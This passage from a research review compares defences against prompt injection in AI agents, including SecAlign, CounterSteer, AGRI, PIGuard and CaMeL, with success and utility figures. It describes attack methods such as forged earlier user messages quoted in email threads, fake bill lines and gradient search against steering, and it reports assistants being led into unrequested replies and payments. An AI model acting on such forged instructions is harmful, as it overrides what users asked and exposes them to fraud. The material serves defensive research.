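SecAlign's gain on AgentDojo came with severe losses on other tasks. People often put a worked example in a prompt to show the model what they want. On school maths problems with one such example, the undefended Llama model was 93.7% accurate and the SecAlign version was 2.0% accurate, often because it answered the example instead of the question. Without the example, the SecAlign version scored 92.2%, so an evaluator who tested only that way would have seen almost no loss. Heads of Security scored 93.2% with the example.

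With no attack, Heads of Security lowered the Llama model's task completion on AgentDyn from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. AgentDyn's material includes helpful instructions that the assistant needs to follow, and a model that learns to disregard instructions in retrieved text may disregard those too. SecAlign's gain suggests that this doesn't fully explain the drop.

These results disprove the general claim that security must reduce utility, but both defences have drawbacks. A company would need to test the defended model on its own kind of work, including long conversations and prompts with examples.

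### CounterSteer on five models

Russinovich fitted CounterSteer separately to each of five models, because the pattern it subtracts from a model's internal activity differs between models. He tested all five on the same 180 AgentDojo cases with fixed attacks.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CounterSteer | Ordinary utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
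| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

CounterSteer reduces the success rate of AutoDojo's adaptive attacks from 67.3% without a defence to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b, and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B.

A developer can't remove the remaining loss of utility by adjusting the strength alone. On gpt-oss-20b, no strength that clearly reduced attacks kept more than 95% of ordinary utility. On Qwen3-30B, the collapse described earlier begins just above the strength Russinovich chose. Subtracting random patterns of the same size sometimes reduced utility more than subtracting the fitted pattern did. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from disturbing the model at all.

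CounterSteer adds almost no delay. Reading a prompt took 0.181 seconds with it and 0.182 without. But the model reasons less well about text that CounterSteer has treated. When Russinovich tested gpt-oss-20b with standard questions placed inside treated text, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points and compliance with formatting instructions fell by 15.2. Performance on school maths was unaffected.

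AGRI, a competing defence, looks for signs of an attack inside the model and then inserts a warning into its reasoning. In a direct comparison on gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time with AGRI and 9.1% with CounterSteer, but AGRI kept 78.0% of utility while CounterSteer kept 90.6%. On Qwen3-30B, AGRI kept all of the utility, but attacks succeeded less often with CounterSteer. Neither defence dominates the other on either model. AGRI also made the model reread its material, so the model processed about ten times as much text.

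How much utility a filter removes depends on how capable the model is. PIGuard reduced attack success to zero on GLM-4.5-Air, but the model kept only 57.8% of its utility. With the same filter, Llama-3.1-8B kept 92.3% of its utility, and attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B could finish only about a quarter of the tasks without the filter, so false alarms had fewer successful tasks to disrupt. A filter that removes little utility from a weak assistant may therefore remove much more when the company upgrades the model.

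Russinovich also gave an attacker the exact pattern and strength, and the attack succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases. This result isn't comparable with the 90% for Heads of Security under full access, because the cases and attacks were different. Russinovich used GCG, an older search method, while Shilov and colleagues started from a stronger method and improved it.

On gpt-oss-20b, the only attacks that still worked against CounterSteer were in cases where the user had told the assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as paying whatever a bill requested. These made up 36 of the 180 cases. In the 141 other cases that Russinovich counted, no attacks succeeded, compared with 39% without a defence.

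### Limiting what untrusted text can do

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits the damage planted text can do if it fools the model. It works out from the user's request which steps to take and where information may flow, then enforces rules on each action. If the user asks for the meeting notes to go to Anna, an instruction hidden in the notes can't add a second recipient. More persuasive wording doesn't help the attacker, because the rules apply whether or not the model is fooled.

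Shilov and colleagues point out that CaMeL can't stop an attack that affects only what the assistant writes, such as a biased summary of a web page. It also can't tell a false bill from a real one. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, the winning attack was a fake line on a bill, which contains no instruction. This attack succeeded nearly half the time against both CounterSteer and SecAlign. Russinovich notes that designs like CaMeL explicitly don't aim to stop such attacks.

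Preventing outside text from influencing an assistant's actions reduces its usefulness more when the right action often depends on something it reads. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An assistant restricted in this way will ignore the approval even when it is genuine. *PISmith* adds that someone has to write suitable rules for each application, and that the rules don't help with tasks like answering questions or summarising, where there are few actions to restrict.

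Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, instead of restricting the model's actions. They are trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, not prompt injection, and their main drawbacks are refusals of harmless requests and the computation needed to run the filters. They therefore don't belong on the same chart as CaMeL, which defends against different attackers, and a company could need both.

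### When a real request and a forged one look the same

Some attacks contain nothing that a defence can detect. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. A language model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply anyway, and revised them up to 15 times in each of three runs. Ordinary emails falsely claiming permission worked 0.67% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the revised emails worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. The same emails worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

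The test was unnecessarily hard because the assistant was instructed to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. Asking the user would have been the simplest way to check a forged message.

Training a model to ignore planted instructions did not help with this kind of judgement. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email claimed prior permission, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply 54.0% of the time, and the version trained with SecAlign did so 88.2% of the time. When asked to flag suspicious emails, the SecAlign version also caught fewer of the attacks, 54.6% compared with 89.8% for the undefended model. Shilov and colleagues saw a similar fall with Heads of Security on gpt-oss-20b, from 11.0% to 3.1%.

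Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a limit that applies to any defence. Consider two situations. In one, the user really did approve a payment. In the other, an attacker has forged the approval, and everything the system can see is identical. Let p be the probability that the system pays when it sees this information. Since it sees the same thing both times, p is the same in both situations, so

probability of wrongly paying the attacker = p,
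probability of wrongly blocking the real request = 1 − p.

The two rates add up to 1 whatever the system does, so at least one is 50% or more. If the system always makes the same choice, one of them is 100%. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected cost changes linearly with p and is therefore lowest when the system either always pays or always blocks. Which of these is better depends on the costs that determine the operating point.

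The way out is to get information that differs between the two situations. The system could ask the user, verify a digital signature or look up the approval in the company's records. Suppose that a check confirms 95% of real approvals and 2% of forged ones, and the system pays only when the check succeeds. It then blocks 5% of real requests and pays 2% of forged ones, and the two error rates add up to 7%. In general the sum is

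1 − (share of real requests confirmed − share of forged requests confirmed),

which goes back to 1 if the check confirms both equally often. Each check covers only some claims, though. A signature can prove who sent an email, but it can't prove that an important client is really about to leave.

The theorem doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every system, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. They argue separately that these pairs will become more common as assistants work with less supervision. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average attack success rate. If only 20 of 1,000 attacks looked exactly like genuine requests, a defence could in principle block the other 980 without blocking any honest user. The low attack success rates on AgentDojo are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they are weak evidence of how a system would handle a well-forged approval.
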